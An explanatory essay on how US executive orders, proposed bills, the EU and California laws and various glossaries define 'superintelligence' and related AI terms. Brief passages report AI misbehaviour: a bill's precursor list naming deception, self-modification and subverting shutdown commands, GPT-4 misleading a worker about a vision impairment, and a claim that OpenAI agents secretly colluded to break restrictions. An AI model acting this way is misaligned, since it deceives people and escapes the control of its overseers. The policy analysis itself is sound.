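The order applies to every executive department and agency. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's alert *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), agencies must use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in their letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits. The order doesn't change statutes or existing regulations, contracts or grants.

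It also doesn't say where superintelligence begins, because it defines "Super Intelligence" as whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence. That law covers machine-based systems that pursue objectives set by people, by making predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence a real or virtual environment. CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401* adds that these systems perceive an environment, automatically turn what they perceive into a model, and use the model to work out options.

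An ordinary spam filter does all of this. People give it the objective of catching junk mail. It takes in messages, builds a statistical model of what junk looks like, and uses the model to decide where each new message goes. So the federal government's definition of "Super Intelligence" includes software that has been sorting email for more than twenty years. A fixed list of blocked addresses probably wouldn't qualify, because it doesn't build a model.

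The order's stated reasons describe much more impressive systems. Giella quotes its claims that the best current systems go well beyond imitating or automating "discrete aspects of human intelligence" and that the new name better captures their promise. Trump gave a blunter reason at the United Nations a week before he signed the order, when, as Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) recounts, he said the word "artificial" "makes it sound fake".

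The first reason has some merit, because the name "artificial intelligence" dates from the 1950s, when no machine could prove new theorems. But the argument is about frontier systems, so it doesn't support renaming other software, such as spam filters. A term reserved for frontier systems would have suited the argument better, although somebody would have had to decide which systems qualify.

Keeping the old definition was legally cautious because it didn't immediately change any company's obligations or require anyone to reopen a contract. But the rebranding makes communication harder for people who already used the word "superintelligence". Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, an explainer for the news site Defense One, describes Trump as rebranding AI with "an existing term of art". A federal official who wants to warn about a machine that outperforms everybody now has to find another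 word for it or specify that they mean "superintelligence" in the older sense.

### Sixty days to write a definition

*Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the order gave the President's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose legislative language defining SI, including any changes to the legal definition of AI. The 60 days ended on November 28, and no proposal seems to have become public by the first week of December, though Kratsios may have delivered one privately. Only Congress can put a proposed definition into a statute.

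He could suggest changing only the word in the statutes, which would extend the order's approach to all federal law. Or he could write a narrower definition that covers only very capable systems. That would be closer to how AI researchers use "superintelligence", but it could cause problems if it replaced the definition of AI instead of being added alongside it. Wiley Rein expects any change to affect the CHIPS and Science Act and the laws behind federal AI research and standards. Suppose one of these laws funds research on "artificial intelligence", and Congress replaces that term with one that covers only the most capable models. A university team that builds small models to spot crop disease could lose its eligibility for funding, even if Congress didn't intend that.

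### Who uses the new name?

The day after Trump signed the order, California Governor Gavin Newsom issued his own, N-10-26, under which state agencies will keep saying "artificial intelligence" whatever the federal government calls it.

Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, predicted on X in December that Congress wouldn't use "SI" either, except for a frontier language model that has reached or is close to "the high bar of super intelligence." This third meaning is much narrower than Trump's but slightly broader than the usual one, because it includes models that are close to superintelligence but haven't reached it.

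Federal agencies have mostly complied, Giella found, but not consistently. The State Department calls Pax Silica, an initiative to strengthen the AI supply chain, its "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" but uses "AI" four times further down the same page. The Department of Energy announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science", and half of the 12 projects it listed have "AI" in their names. Some of those names would be awkward to convert, such as AXIS, which stands for AI-extended Interfacial Separations. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes voluntary AI standards, has said it is working on the change.

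The confusion over labels is mostly a nuisance, although Trump has called people who still say "artificial intelligence" "the enemy". Wiley Rein warns that federal language may diverge from international standards, state laws and companies' own compliance programs. A company that sells the same software to a federal agency and to California might find "SI" in one set of documents and "AI" in the other. The company could fix that by adding a line saying that the two terms mean the same thing.

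The public argument about whether to build superintelligence is harder to fix. Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and the next day Sanders and Casar proposed to ban it. The two sides do disagree about how tightly to regulate advanced AI, but Sanders isn't trying to ban everything that Trump wants to win. Someone who heard both would naturally assume they meant the same thing by "superintelligence".

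### What the Sanders and Casar bill would ban

Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of their bill, define artificial superintelligence in two ways, and a system only has to meet one of them:

- It can "match or exceed" people's cognitive performance and abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or somebody could easily modify it so that it did.
- It is capable enough to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

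The bill would ban anyone from developing or deploying such a system. A person who tried could spend up to 20 years in prison, and a company would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means the government dissolves it. A new federal department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. The bill would also pause the development of other advanced AI until the department had safety rules in place.

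The first test is much easier to meet than Bostrom's definition, which requires a system to greatly exceed people on virtually all tasks. The test only requires a system to "match" people on a "broad range" of tasks, which could be far fewer. In the summary, "human" could also mean either a typical person or the best expert.

Another 2025 Senate bill, on defense, uses nearly the same words to define "artificial general intelligence" rather than superintelligence. In the text on congress.wiki, the term means systems with the potential to "match or exceed human intelligence" across most cognitive tasks. Most tasks are surely a broad range of tasks, so a system that actually performed at that level would be AGI under this bill and a banned superintelligence under the other.

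This could matter for models that already exist. Sanders and Casar first announced their plan on September 3, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI released Astra the same day. If Astra counts as AGI under the defense bill's definition, the sponsors' wording would require the government to destroy it.

I doubt they intend this, because if the most advanced models of 2026 already counted as superintelligence, the ban would cover them and leave little for the pause to cover. Judges usually try to read a law so that every part of it has an effect, so a court might well conclude that "superintelligence" had to mean something stronger. But a company's lawyers wouldn't want to rely on that with prison sentences at stake.

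The sponsors' other statements also suggest a stronger definition. Sanders described superintelligence on X as "an artificial mind smarter than any human, capable of operating independently beyond our control". *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), an Associated Press report, says the bill covers a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability", and Roll Call also used "exceeds". Under these wordings, a machine that only equaled people would be legal.

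Sanders's post also includes being beyond our control in its definition of superintelligence, but the summary doesn't. The summary's version is better for a ban. If the law covered only uncontrollable machines, every developer would say that its own machine was controllable, and the government would have to prove otherwise before it could act. Supporters of a similar ban in Britain, where the campaign group ControlAI is working with legislators, have the same problem when they describe superintelligence as uncontrollable. The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes one of them calling it "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres", which may be a good reason to ban it but would be a poor definition.

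### Precursors

The second test, the ability to disempower humanity, is closer to what people fear. It would cover a system that wrote bad poetry but could bring down a government. But nobody can run this test. An evaluator can measure whether a model breaks into computers or persuades people, but has to guess whether those abilities would be enough to disempower humanity.

The bill seems to deal with this by also banning systems that show "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call lists some of them: the capacity to deceive humans, to modify their own functions, or to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, which means helping someone design them better than they otherwise could. The sponsors' first announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), also mentioned systems that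 can subvert shutdown commands.

Evaluators can test for these abilities, and it makes sense to act on early signs if the finished machine might be too powerful to stop. But the list, as reported, is broad. GPT-4 told a worker in 2023 that it had a vision impairment, so even that model could arguably "deceive humans". A coding agent that edits its own configuration file modifies its own functions in some sense. The full bill may set thresholds that exclude cases like these. Without them, the ban on precursors would reach much further than the ban on superintelligence.

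According to the summary, the new department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands or carrying out unauthorized cyberattacks. This suggests that a developer wouldn't always have to destroy a model that has some of these abilities and could repair it instead.

### Is it too vague for a criminal law?

American courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids. In 2015, in *Johnson v. United States*, the Supreme Court threw out part of a sentencing law that depended on whether a type of crime involved "a serious potential risk" of injury. Judges had to imagine a typical example of each crime and guess how risky it was.

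"A broad range of domains or tasks" might do better than that. The Court said it didn't doubt laws that require judging how risky a defendant's actual conduct was, and a court applying the Sanders and Casar bill would have an actual system to examine. The new department could help by publishing a list of tests. The clause about systems that somebody could easily modify is more worrying, since applying it means judging a version that may not exist yet. Astra, for example, did far better on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles with an adapter than without one. Before releasing the unmodified model, a developer would want to know whether it already counted as a system that could "easily be modified" to match people.

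Supporters can accept all this and still prefer a broad definition. If you think superintelligence might kill everybody, banning a few useful models by mistake is a much smaller error than permitting a dangerous one. An unclear boundary might also make companies stay well away from it. The sponsors argue that companies are already losing control of their AI systems. Their September 3 announcement says that over 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet, sent one another secret messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions, and that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to find out. It also says that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all promised to stop or pause under certain conditions, and presents the bill as a way to hold them to those promises.

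Some people inside the companies agree. Cappelletti quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly, and that this was not a gamble to take. Swante Scholz, who works at Google DeepMind but was speaking for himself, thought existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome on the current path.

Some critics of the bill do think superintelligence could be dangerous. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking it seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". Others object to pausing in the United States without an international agreement, according to Casar. He stressed that the bill wouldn't pause all AI and said he was excited about medical breakthroughs. A narrow system that designs drugs would probably fall outside the main ban, but a general model that could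 do a scientist's whole job might not. Some of the breakthroughs he hopes for may require such a model.

The bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it when a new Congress meets in January. They could then choose between "match" and "exceed".

### The narrower bill from 2025

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Republican and a Democrat, had already defined artificial superintelligence in a 2025 bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. In their definition, a system must have three characteristics, or be easy to modify so that it has them:

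1. It can operate by itself for long stretches in open-ended environments, in pursuit of broad objectives.
2. It can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks.
3. It could potentially change or improve its own functions in ways that might get around human control.

The second item is so close to the Sanders and Casar wording that their later bill probably borrowed from it. But Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 definition requires all three of its characteristics, while Sanders and Casar's 2026 definition requires only one of its two. A system that matches people across most tasks but only answers questions and can't act by itself would therefore meet the 2026 definition but not the 2025 one.

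Much less depends on the 2025 definition, though, because that bill doesn't ban superintelligence. It would set up a Department of Energy program to test advanced AI, including through classified tests and attempts to get past the models' safeguards. Violators would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day, according to Congress Docket's summary. The program would also help Congress assess the risk of superintelligence and, according to the text on congress.wiki, develop options, including nationalization, for preventing or managing it if it "seems likely to arise". The department would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days.

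Evaluators can therefore use the definition to decide what to look for. If two of them disagree about whether a model is superintelligent, they can report the disagreement, but in a criminal case a prosecutor and a jury have to decide whether the model meets the definition.

### Counting calculations instead

Hawley and Blumenthal used the amount of computation in training, rather than their definition of superintelligence, to decide which developers have to take part in testing. The program would cover any system trained with more than 10^26 operations, where an operation is a single calculation, such as a multiplication.

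The European Union and California use the same approach in existing laws. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as posing "systemic risk" by default if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. Neither law defines superintelligence or bans models above its threshold. Their requirements for developers include publishing or maintaining safety plans and reporting serious incidents. In California, the heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

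A common rule of thumb for estimating training compute is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below both thresholds. Training one with ten times as many parameters on twice as many tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^26, which is above both.

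A developer can do this calculation before training, but nobody can be sure what a model will be able to do until it exists. An inspector can also check the result against the developer's chips, electricity and cloud bills. Companies don't have to argue about what intelligence is, though they may disagree about how to count some of the work.

The weakness of this threshold is that it measures the compute used to train a model, not the model's abilities. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, a model just as dangerous as one that takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations today would take 6 × 10^25 next year, which is below California's line, and 7.5 × 10^24 after four years, which is below the EU's. A small model can also pick up some of a larger one's abilities with little compute by learning from its answers, and a specialized biology model might be dangerous without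 coming near the threshold. Training compute also ignores how many copies of a model a company runs, so the thousand fast copies of a human-level system would count the same as one.

In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that thresholds like these are shortsighted and likely to fail, because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended a more modest use in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They would use compute as a first filter to find models that deserve a closer look, then rely on other evidence to decide what to do about each one.

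I find the modest version convincing, and the EU's law is fairly close to it. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it doesn't pose systemic risk, and the European Commission can add a model below the threshold because of its abilities or number of users. The Commission can also change the threshold. California's technology department has to review the state's definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can change them.

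### Three systems under six rules

The table applies the definitions to three systems: a spam filter that learns from examples, one of the strongest models of late 2026, and an imaginary system that is better than every human at everything and can act by itself.

| Rule | Spam filter | Late-2026 model | Better than everyone at everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14434 | Renamed | Renamed | Renamed |
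| Sanders and Casar, main definition | Allowed | Arguably banned | Banned |
| Sanders and Casar, precursors | Allowed | Probably banned | Banned |
| Hawley and Blumenthal, superintelligence | No | Unclear | Yes, but not banned |
| EU AI Act, 10^25 operations | No | Yes, but not banned | Depends on its training |
| California's SB 53, 10^26 operations | No | Probably, but not banned | Depends on its training |

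The order treats all three systems alike, so an agency can't use it to decide which of them to worry about. That is fine for a rule about names, but it would be a flaw if Congress wrote the same definition into a safety law.

The wording of a ban matters most for the late-2026 model. The model clearly matches people at a broad range of tasks if that means mathematics, programming and answering questions, but not if the range has to include judging research or handling objects. Even a vague ban is clear about the spam filter and the imaginary system, because both are far from the threshold.

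The two compute rules are the most exact in the table, but they are also the only safety rules that might not cover the imaginary system. For now they are likely to cover it, because the most capable models also tend to use the most training compute. That could change if somebody found a way to train such models with much less compute.

Hawley and Blumenthal's combination looks better to me than either method alone. It uses a number to determine who must take part in testing, and a description of dangerous abilities to guide the testers. The description can stay somewhat vague because a developer with a borderline model faces more tests, not prison. A permanent ban needs a more precise definition, which the Sanders and Casar summary doesn't yet have.

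## Which glossaries and taxonomies exist, and does anyone use them?

Researchers, standards bodies and governments have published glossaries, which list terms with their definitions, and taxonomies, which sort things such as risks into classes. Some of the official ones do get used, because other organizations copy from them. But the official ones mostly leave out the hypothetical machines that worry AI safety researchers, and there is less evidence that anyone relies on the glossaries and taxonomies that include those machines.

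### Glossaries of hypothetical machines

The AI Impacts glossary has 71 entries, and 31 of them cite Bostrom's 2014 book. Several others, such as "singleton" and "orthogonality thesis", are also his terms. The glossary works well as a companion to the book. For example, it defines "perverse instantiation" as achieving a goal in a destructive way that nobody foresaw, such as making people smile by paralyzing their faces.

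Besides superintelligence, the glossary defines seed AI as "a modest AI which can bootstrap into an impressive AI". It has no entry for "neuromorphic" or "alignment", and the newest work it cites is from 2015. It also contains at least one slip, defining a "macrostructural development accelerator" as an imagined lever that slows history down.

The Institute for Law & AI review, by Matthijs Maas, collects rival definitions without choosing between them. It sorts 69 terms for advanced AI into four groups, by whether they emphasize the AI's form, how people might build it, its effects on society, or particular dangerous capabilities. "Seed AI" would fit best in the second group because it describes how a machine becomes powerful, while "superintelligence" describes the result.

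Maas doesn't think any one definition is best for everyone, because people define AI to build it, study it or regulate it. A definition that suits one purpose can fail at another. In the 1990s, for example, American export controls defined a "high-performance computer" as one that could do 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers soon reached that speed, and officials had to change the number six times within a decade. The compute thresholds in today's AI laws could become outdated in the same way.

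The review mostly leaves out terms for desirable kinds of AI, such as "aligned AI" and "trustworthy AI". The official glossaries are largely about trustworthy AI, so they overlap with the review less than you might expect.

### Official vocabularies

A small group of European and American experts wrote the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence*. They chose terms by asking whether each was essential to a risk-based approach to AI and whether defining it would help the two sides cooperate. The first edition, from 2023, has 65 terms. It gives a European definition, an American one, or both, and then the agreed version, for which the experts picked one side's wording, combined the two, or wrote their own.

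For "safety", the European column quoted Dario Amodei and other AI researchers on reducing the risk of accidents from machine learning. The American column quoted an engineering standard, under which a system should not endanger life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions. The experts adopted the American wording unchanged. This definition is close to the sense Khlaaf wants AI researchers to use.

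Combining definitions worked less well for "adversarial machine learning". The European definition described an input designed to fool a model, and the American one described designing models that resist such attacks. The first edition joined them, so the term covered both attack and defense. The second edition defines the term only as a field of study.

The experts also left 41 terms "pending" to avoid interfering with lawmakers who were still defining them. These included "artificial intelligence", "AGI", "harm", "incident" and "risk", even though the vocabulary was meant to support a risk-based approach.

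The second edition of the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's AI glossary came out in April 2024, after 34 contributions from outside experts. It added 13 terms and amended 24, but it still has no entry for "risk" or "AGI". Another 24 of the original terms had drawn no comments, which the Council's experts took as evidence of an emerging consensus. With only 34 contributions, it could just as easily mean that nobody thought those entries were worth commenting on.

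*The Language of Trustworthy AI* (Atherton, Schwartz and colleagues, 2023) describes a glossary from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that draws its definitions from standards, journals, textbooks, journalism and other glossaries, and allows up to five per term. It has 511 terms, of which 218 have at least two definitions. The aim was "not to declare one specific meaning" but to make people aware of the different ones. Showing readers that a word is ambiguous can prevent a verbal dispute, but two companies could both follow the glossary and still use a word differently.

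Elham Tabassi, a NIST official who also worked on the transatlantic list, said in Defense One's *NIST wants a dictionary of AI development* (2023) that it was "difficult, but really important" for everyone to understand terms such as "bias" in the same way. The transatlantic experts' first entry for AI bias described only the harmful kind. Their second edition defines "bias" as treating different groups differently and has a separate entry for "harmful bias". A medical AI that recommends breast screening mainly to women would be biased under the newer definition, but probably not harmfully.

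ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), usually known by its number, 22989, is an international standard for experts and non-practitioners. It gives one definition per entry and puts other uses in notes. Entries refer to each other by number, so that "AI system" is supposed to mean the same thing wherever it appears.

Its definition of AGI is undemanding. An AI system qualifies if it "addresses a broad range of tasks with a satisfactory level of performance". Today's chatbots surely do that, and the original ChatGPT arguably did too. A note adds that people often use "AGI" in a stronger sense, for systems that can perform every task a human can. Huang and his critics could therefore both have cited this source when he announced in September that AGI had arrived.

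The January 2025 and 2026 editions of the International AI Safety Report, which a large panel of experts writes for governments, also have glossaries. The 2025 edition defines AGI in something like the stronger sense, as a potential future AI that equals or surpasses people at all or almost all cognitive tasks. The glossaries are mainly meant to help people read the report, so they don't need a standards committee's approval.

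| Glossary | Size | What it does when definitions conflict |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | 71 terms | Usually gives one, often Bostrom's |
| Institute for Law & AI | 69 terms for advanced AI, 101 definitions | Lists and sorts them |
| EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council | 65 terms at first, 13 added later | Picks one, combines them or writes a new one |
| NIST | 511 terms | Gives up to five |
| ISO/IEC 22989 | 35 general terms, plus six specialized groups | Picks one and may add a note |

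### Sorting risks instead of defining words

A taxonomy can show people who use different terms that they are worried about the same thing. The best known for AI risk is the AI Risk Repository, which Peter Slattery and colleagues at MIT launched in 2024. They found 43 earlier frameworks for classifying AI risks by searching academic databases, following up references and asking experts. They copied 777 risks from these frameworks into a public database and classified each one in two ways.

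The first classification sorts risks by cause, recording whether a person or an AI causes the harm, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it happens before or after release. The second sorts risks by the kind of danger. It originally had seven domains, such as misinformation and misuse, divided into 23 subdomains. For both, the researchers started from existing schemes, including one by Yampolskiy, and changed them when risks didn't fit.

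If a chatbot told a patient to take ten times the correct dose of a drug, the harm would be unintentional, caused by an AI after release, and classified under misinformation. If a scammer used the same chatbot to advertise a fake cure, the harm would be intentional, caused by a human, and classified under misuse. A company would need different defenses against the two harms, even though the patient might read an equally false sentence in both cases.

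Slattery and colleagues count a harm as intentional if it is an expected result of pursuing a goal. Like Park's definition of deception, this requires deciding whether an AI has goals, though not whether it is conscious.

The repository also gives one of the better arguments for a shared taxonomy. The average framework mentioned only 34 percent of the subdomains, so a company that used one as its checklist could easily miss most of them. But some frameworks were meant to cover only one area, and the number of frameworks that mention a risk doesn't show how dangerous it is.

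### Glossaries for people from different professions

Some glossaries are for colleagues who don't realize they are using the same word differently. CDAC Network's *SAFE AI glossary*, which the British government funded, is for humanitarian workers and the technologists who build AI with them. A humanitarian may take "model" to mean a prototype. A data scientist may take "protection" to mean cybersecurity, when in humanitarian work it means keeping people safe from violence and abuse. An aid agency that asks for an AI tool with "strong protection" could therefore get one with good cybersecurity instead.

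The AI lexicon from CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, gives "agent" three meanings and labels each by context. In AI generally, an agent is a program that acts on behalf of a person or organization. In reinforcement learning, it is the model being trained. In work on large language models, it is a program that uses such a model to plan and carry out complex tasks. The labels let engineers keep the meaning they already use and let outsiders tell which one applies.

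The *AI Cyber Glossary* (2026) from HSCC, a health industry council, is for doctors, managers, lawyers and security staff in American healthcare. Many entries have both a basic and an advanced definition. HSCC argues that inconsistent terms create risk in contracts, purchasing and patient safety. That is plausible, but the glossary gives no example of this happening.

Countries can need shared glossaries too. In 2008, American and Chinese scientists published a glossary of about 1,000 nuclear security terms in both languages. One difficulty was that *weishe*, the usual Chinese word for "deterrence", can also suggest coercion. In 2015, the five official nuclear powers published a shared glossary, and China led the work. In unofficial talks, experts from the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have also worked on shared definitions of AI terms. Chinese uses *anquan* for both "safety"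 and "security", so an American delegate who proposed cooperation on AI safety but not AI security would have to explain the difference before anyone could agree to it.

### Do the glossaries agree?

Different glossaries often define a term in similar words. The table shows four terms for which the differences matter, each with an example that fits one definition better than the other.

| Term | One definition | Another definition | Example |
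|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | Engineered system that produces outputs for human-defined objectives (ISO/IEC) | Machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs (EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council) | A fixed list of blocked email addresses |
| Autonomy | Ability to change its own goal or intended use without outside control (ISO/IEC) | Ability to operate without human intervention (EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council) | A driverless taxi |
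| Red teaming | Imitating an attacker to test an organization's security (EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council) | Testing an AI for weaknesses, including harmful outputs (HSCC) | Coaxing a chatbot into explaining how to make a poison |
| Risk | Probability and severity of harm (EU AI Act) | Effect of uncertainty on objectives, good or bad (ISO) | A drug trial that might go better than planned |

Read literally, the ISO/IEC definition of an AI system includes a list of blocked addresses, because the list produces decisions that serve an objective people set. The standard's notes allow a system to use AI techniques but don't require it. The transatlantic definition, which comes from the OECD, would exclude the list because the list doesn't infer anything.

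The two definitions also differ over objectives. The OECD wording covers "explicit or implicit objectives", so it easily applies to an AI agent that has started pursuing a goal nobody gave it. The ISO/IEC wording mentions only objectives that humans define. Such an agent would probably still count as an AI system, since people built it for their own purposes, but a company's lawyers might be able to argue otherwise.

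The disagreement over "autonomy" is more serious. A driverless taxi operates without human intervention but goes where the passenger asks, so it is autonomous in the transatlantic sense but not in the ISO/IEC one. A machine that changed its own goals without oversight would be close to what many safety researchers mean by loss of control. A law banning "autonomous AI" would therefore affect almost no existing products under the ISO/IEC definition, but might ban robot vacuum cleaners under the transatlantic one.

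The term "red teaming" could mislead a bank about its supplier's chatbot. HSCC explicitly distinguishes AI red teaming from traditional penetration testing, while the transatlantic entry describes something much closer to the traditional practice. A glossary could clear this up, but only if the bank knew which one the supplier had used.

The European Union Agency for Railways' *Risk* reproduces the ISO definition of risk, in which the effect of uncertainty can be "positive or negative". This suits a business that manages opportunities and threats together, but it would be a strange way to talk about human extinction. ISO (2022) accepts that particular fields may need to replace its vocabulary with their own terms, so nobody has to use this definition for AI safety. But a company's finance and safety teams could both report on "AI risk" while measuring different things.

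### Who uses them?

ISO/IEC 22989 has the clearest record of formal adoption. The European version, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2023), copies its text unchanged. Standards bodies in 34 countries had to adopt the European version and withdraw any conflicting national standards by December 2023. Japan, Australia, Brazil and India also have identical versions, according to the catalog entry for ISO/IEC (2022).

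That doesn't show that engineers in those countries have changed how they talk, because a national body can adopt a standard that few people read, and this one costs money. Reuse by other writers is better evidence. W3C's *AI Technology Concepts*, a vocabulary that helps computers exchange descriptions of AI systems, bases its concepts partly on ISO/IEC 22989. HSCC's advanced definition of an AI system is almost word for word the ISO/IEC one.

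NIST's glossary has had some influence in the same way. HITRUST, a company that certifies organizations' information security, takes many of the AI definitions in its *Glossary additions* from the NIST glossary. It altered some of them, for example by removing language specific to the US government, and it marks the ones it changed. Without those marks, readers might assume that two organizations citing NIST were using identical definitions.

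The European Union's AI Act is an important exception to the success of ISO/IEC 22989, because its definition of an AI system follows the OECD's wording instead. The second edition of the transatlantic glossary also follows the OECD's wording for that term, and it takes its definition of "deep fake" from the Act, after the first edition had left the term pending. When a glossary follows lawmakers, as this one did for these terms, it can help people use the terms consistently afterwards, but it can't prevent a bad definition in the law.

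CSET's *The Inigo Montoya Problem for Trustworthy AI* examined 2.3 million AI papers from 2010 to 2021 and found that about 14 percent used at least one of 13 trustworthy-AI keywords, drawn from NIST's framework for managing AI risk. Such counts don't settle whether people follow a glossary, and these papers came out before NIST's glossary, so they can't show its effect. Measuring that effect would require comparing how researchers used the words before and after the glossary appeared, to see whether their usage moved towards its definitions. This would be hard for words that NIST defines in several ways.

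### Revised, delayed or left alone

AI vocabulary changes quickly, so a glossary soon becomes less useful if nobody updates it. ISO/IEC 22989 came out a few months before ChatGPT and didn't define "generative AI" or "large language model". A draft amendment, ISO/IEC (2025), adds both, and national bodies voted on it until November 2025. The European version is planned for March 2027, more than four years after ChatGPT's release. Work on another amendment began in October 2025, according to *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology*, a project page from the German standards body DIN.

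The draft also briefly describes AI alignment as ensuring that the use and outcomes of AI systems are "aligned with the values and expectations of humans". This description uses "aligned" to explain "alignment". It also doesn't specify which humans, so a bank that wants its chatbot to sell mortgages and a customer who wants a cheap mortgage could both accept it.

Smaller organizations can update their glossaries and taxonomies faster. *Update to key terms for AI governance*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, added "compute" because access to computing power had become a policy problem. The MIT team has kept adding to its repository, which now has more than 1,600 risks, and has created a subdomain for dangers from AI systems interacting with one another.

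Other efforts have slowed or stopped. NIST published a trial version of its glossary as a spreadsheet in March 2023. In July 2026, NIST's *Glossary* page still described it as a beta and promised a final release "at a later date". The transatlantic list may not get a third edition. Nextgov's *US, EU update shared AI taxonomy, unveil new research alliance* (2024) reports that officials announced the second edition at a meeting in Leuven, Belgium. That seems to have been the last ministerial meeting of the EU-US Trade and Technology Council.

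Plenty of glossaries already existed when the experts in Gekker and colleagues' 2026 exercise listed a standard taxonomy among their priorities. The experts would have had little reason to ask for another if the existing ones had solved the problem. Like most of the terms in Cunningham's catalog, a new glossary could easily end up being used only by the people who created it.

### Why the official lists leave out seed AI

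Neither edition of the transatlantic list defines seed AI, neuromorphic AI or superintelligence. All three are also missing from the general AI terms in ISO/IEC 22989 and from the new definitions in its draft amendment.

Part of the explanation is probably that standards are mainly for things people can build, buy or inspect. Nobody sells a seed AI, so buyers don't need a definition of one. There must be other reasons too, because ISO/IEC 22989 defines AGI, and the transatlantic experts at least put it on their pending list.

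The way committees choose definitions probably also keeps some terms out of official glossaries. When the transatlantic experts revised their list, they paid special attention to proposals "backed by authoritative references", such as standards, academic literature and policy documents. "Seed AI" comes from a mailing list and spread through web forums, so it can be left out because no official glossary already includes it. Favoring terms with authoritative references is a reasonable way to exclude jargon that may not last, and "seed AI" has faded. It works less well for "recursive self-improvement", which companies and journalists now use often but the transatlantic list also omits.

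Neither explanation accounts for the absence of "neuromorphic", because neuromorphic chips exist and have a large academic literature. Hardware isn't excluded either, since ISO/IEC 22989 defines a type of custom chip. The committees may have considered neuromorphic computing too specialized. The transatlantic list's closest entry is "neural network", which describes some networks as meant to simulate biological neurons but most as drawing "only loose inspiration from biology".

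The reasons for leaving "superintelligence" out of glossaries have become weaker. In 2022 a standards committee could treat it as a word from philosophy and science fiction. By the end of 2026 it was the executive branch's name for AI and the subject of a proposed criminal law. NIST has to follow the President's order, so it may soon need an entry for "Super Intelligence" broad enough to include spam filters. Under its usual method, it could list Bostrom's definition alongside that one.

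## How can one definition serve both specialists and laypeople?

One definition can serve both groups if it has a plain version and a technical version that cover exactly the same things, so that readers of either can agree on what the term applies to. *Terminology work* (ISO 704, 2009), a standard for writing definitions, gives two such versions for "heart attack". The general version describes damage to heart muscle that gets too little blood, and the specialist version begins "infarction of the myocardium resulting typically from coronary occlusion".

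The standard also warns that changing what a definition covers creates a new concept. If the plain version of "superintelligence" covers a chatbot that the technical version excludes, the writer has defined two concepts under one name.

### Does the word need work?

Jeffrey Snover, a retired engineer who worked at Microsoft and Google, has published criteria for deciding which words in the AI debate need standard definitions. He is now a fellow at Harvard, where he is mapping the incompatible vocabularies of three camps, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Jeffrey Snover*. Roughly, accelerationists fear falling behind, "safetyists" fear extinction, and skeptics fear the power of big technology companies.

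Snover (2026), in *“Risk” vs. “Risk” vs. “Risk”*, gives the example of a congressional hearing where everybody agrees that AI needs "stronger oversight". The safetyist wants a kill switch, the accelerationist wants someone to check the logs after release, and the skeptic wants the affected communities to decide. He standardizes a term only if it meets four criteria:

1. More than one camp uses it.
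2. The camps' shares of its use are fairly balanced, with a Shannon entropy of at least 0.60.
3. The camps use it differently, with a "distance" between their meanings of at least 0.40.
4. A person has checked the result.

"Compute" failed the third test, because all the camps used it but meant roughly the same thing.

Shannon entropy measures how evenly something is spread across groups. If p is each group's share, the formula is:

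H = −Σ p × log₂(p)

Suppose three camps account for 50, 30 and 20 percent of a term's uses. Their contributions to the entropy are 0.500, 0.521 and 0.464 bits, for a total of 1.485. The maximum for three camps is log₂(3), or 1.585 bits, which they reach when their shares are equal. The normalized entropy is therefore 1.485/1.585, or 0.94, on a scale from 0 (one camp accounts for every use) to 1 (all shares are equal), so the term passes easily.

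Snover doesn't say whether his 0.60 threshold refers to normalized entropy or to bits, and this can change the result. If three camps have shares of 85, 10 and 5 percent, the entropy is 0.75 bits, which passes, but the normalized entropy is 0.47, which fails. The normalized version is better because it means the same thing however many camps there are.

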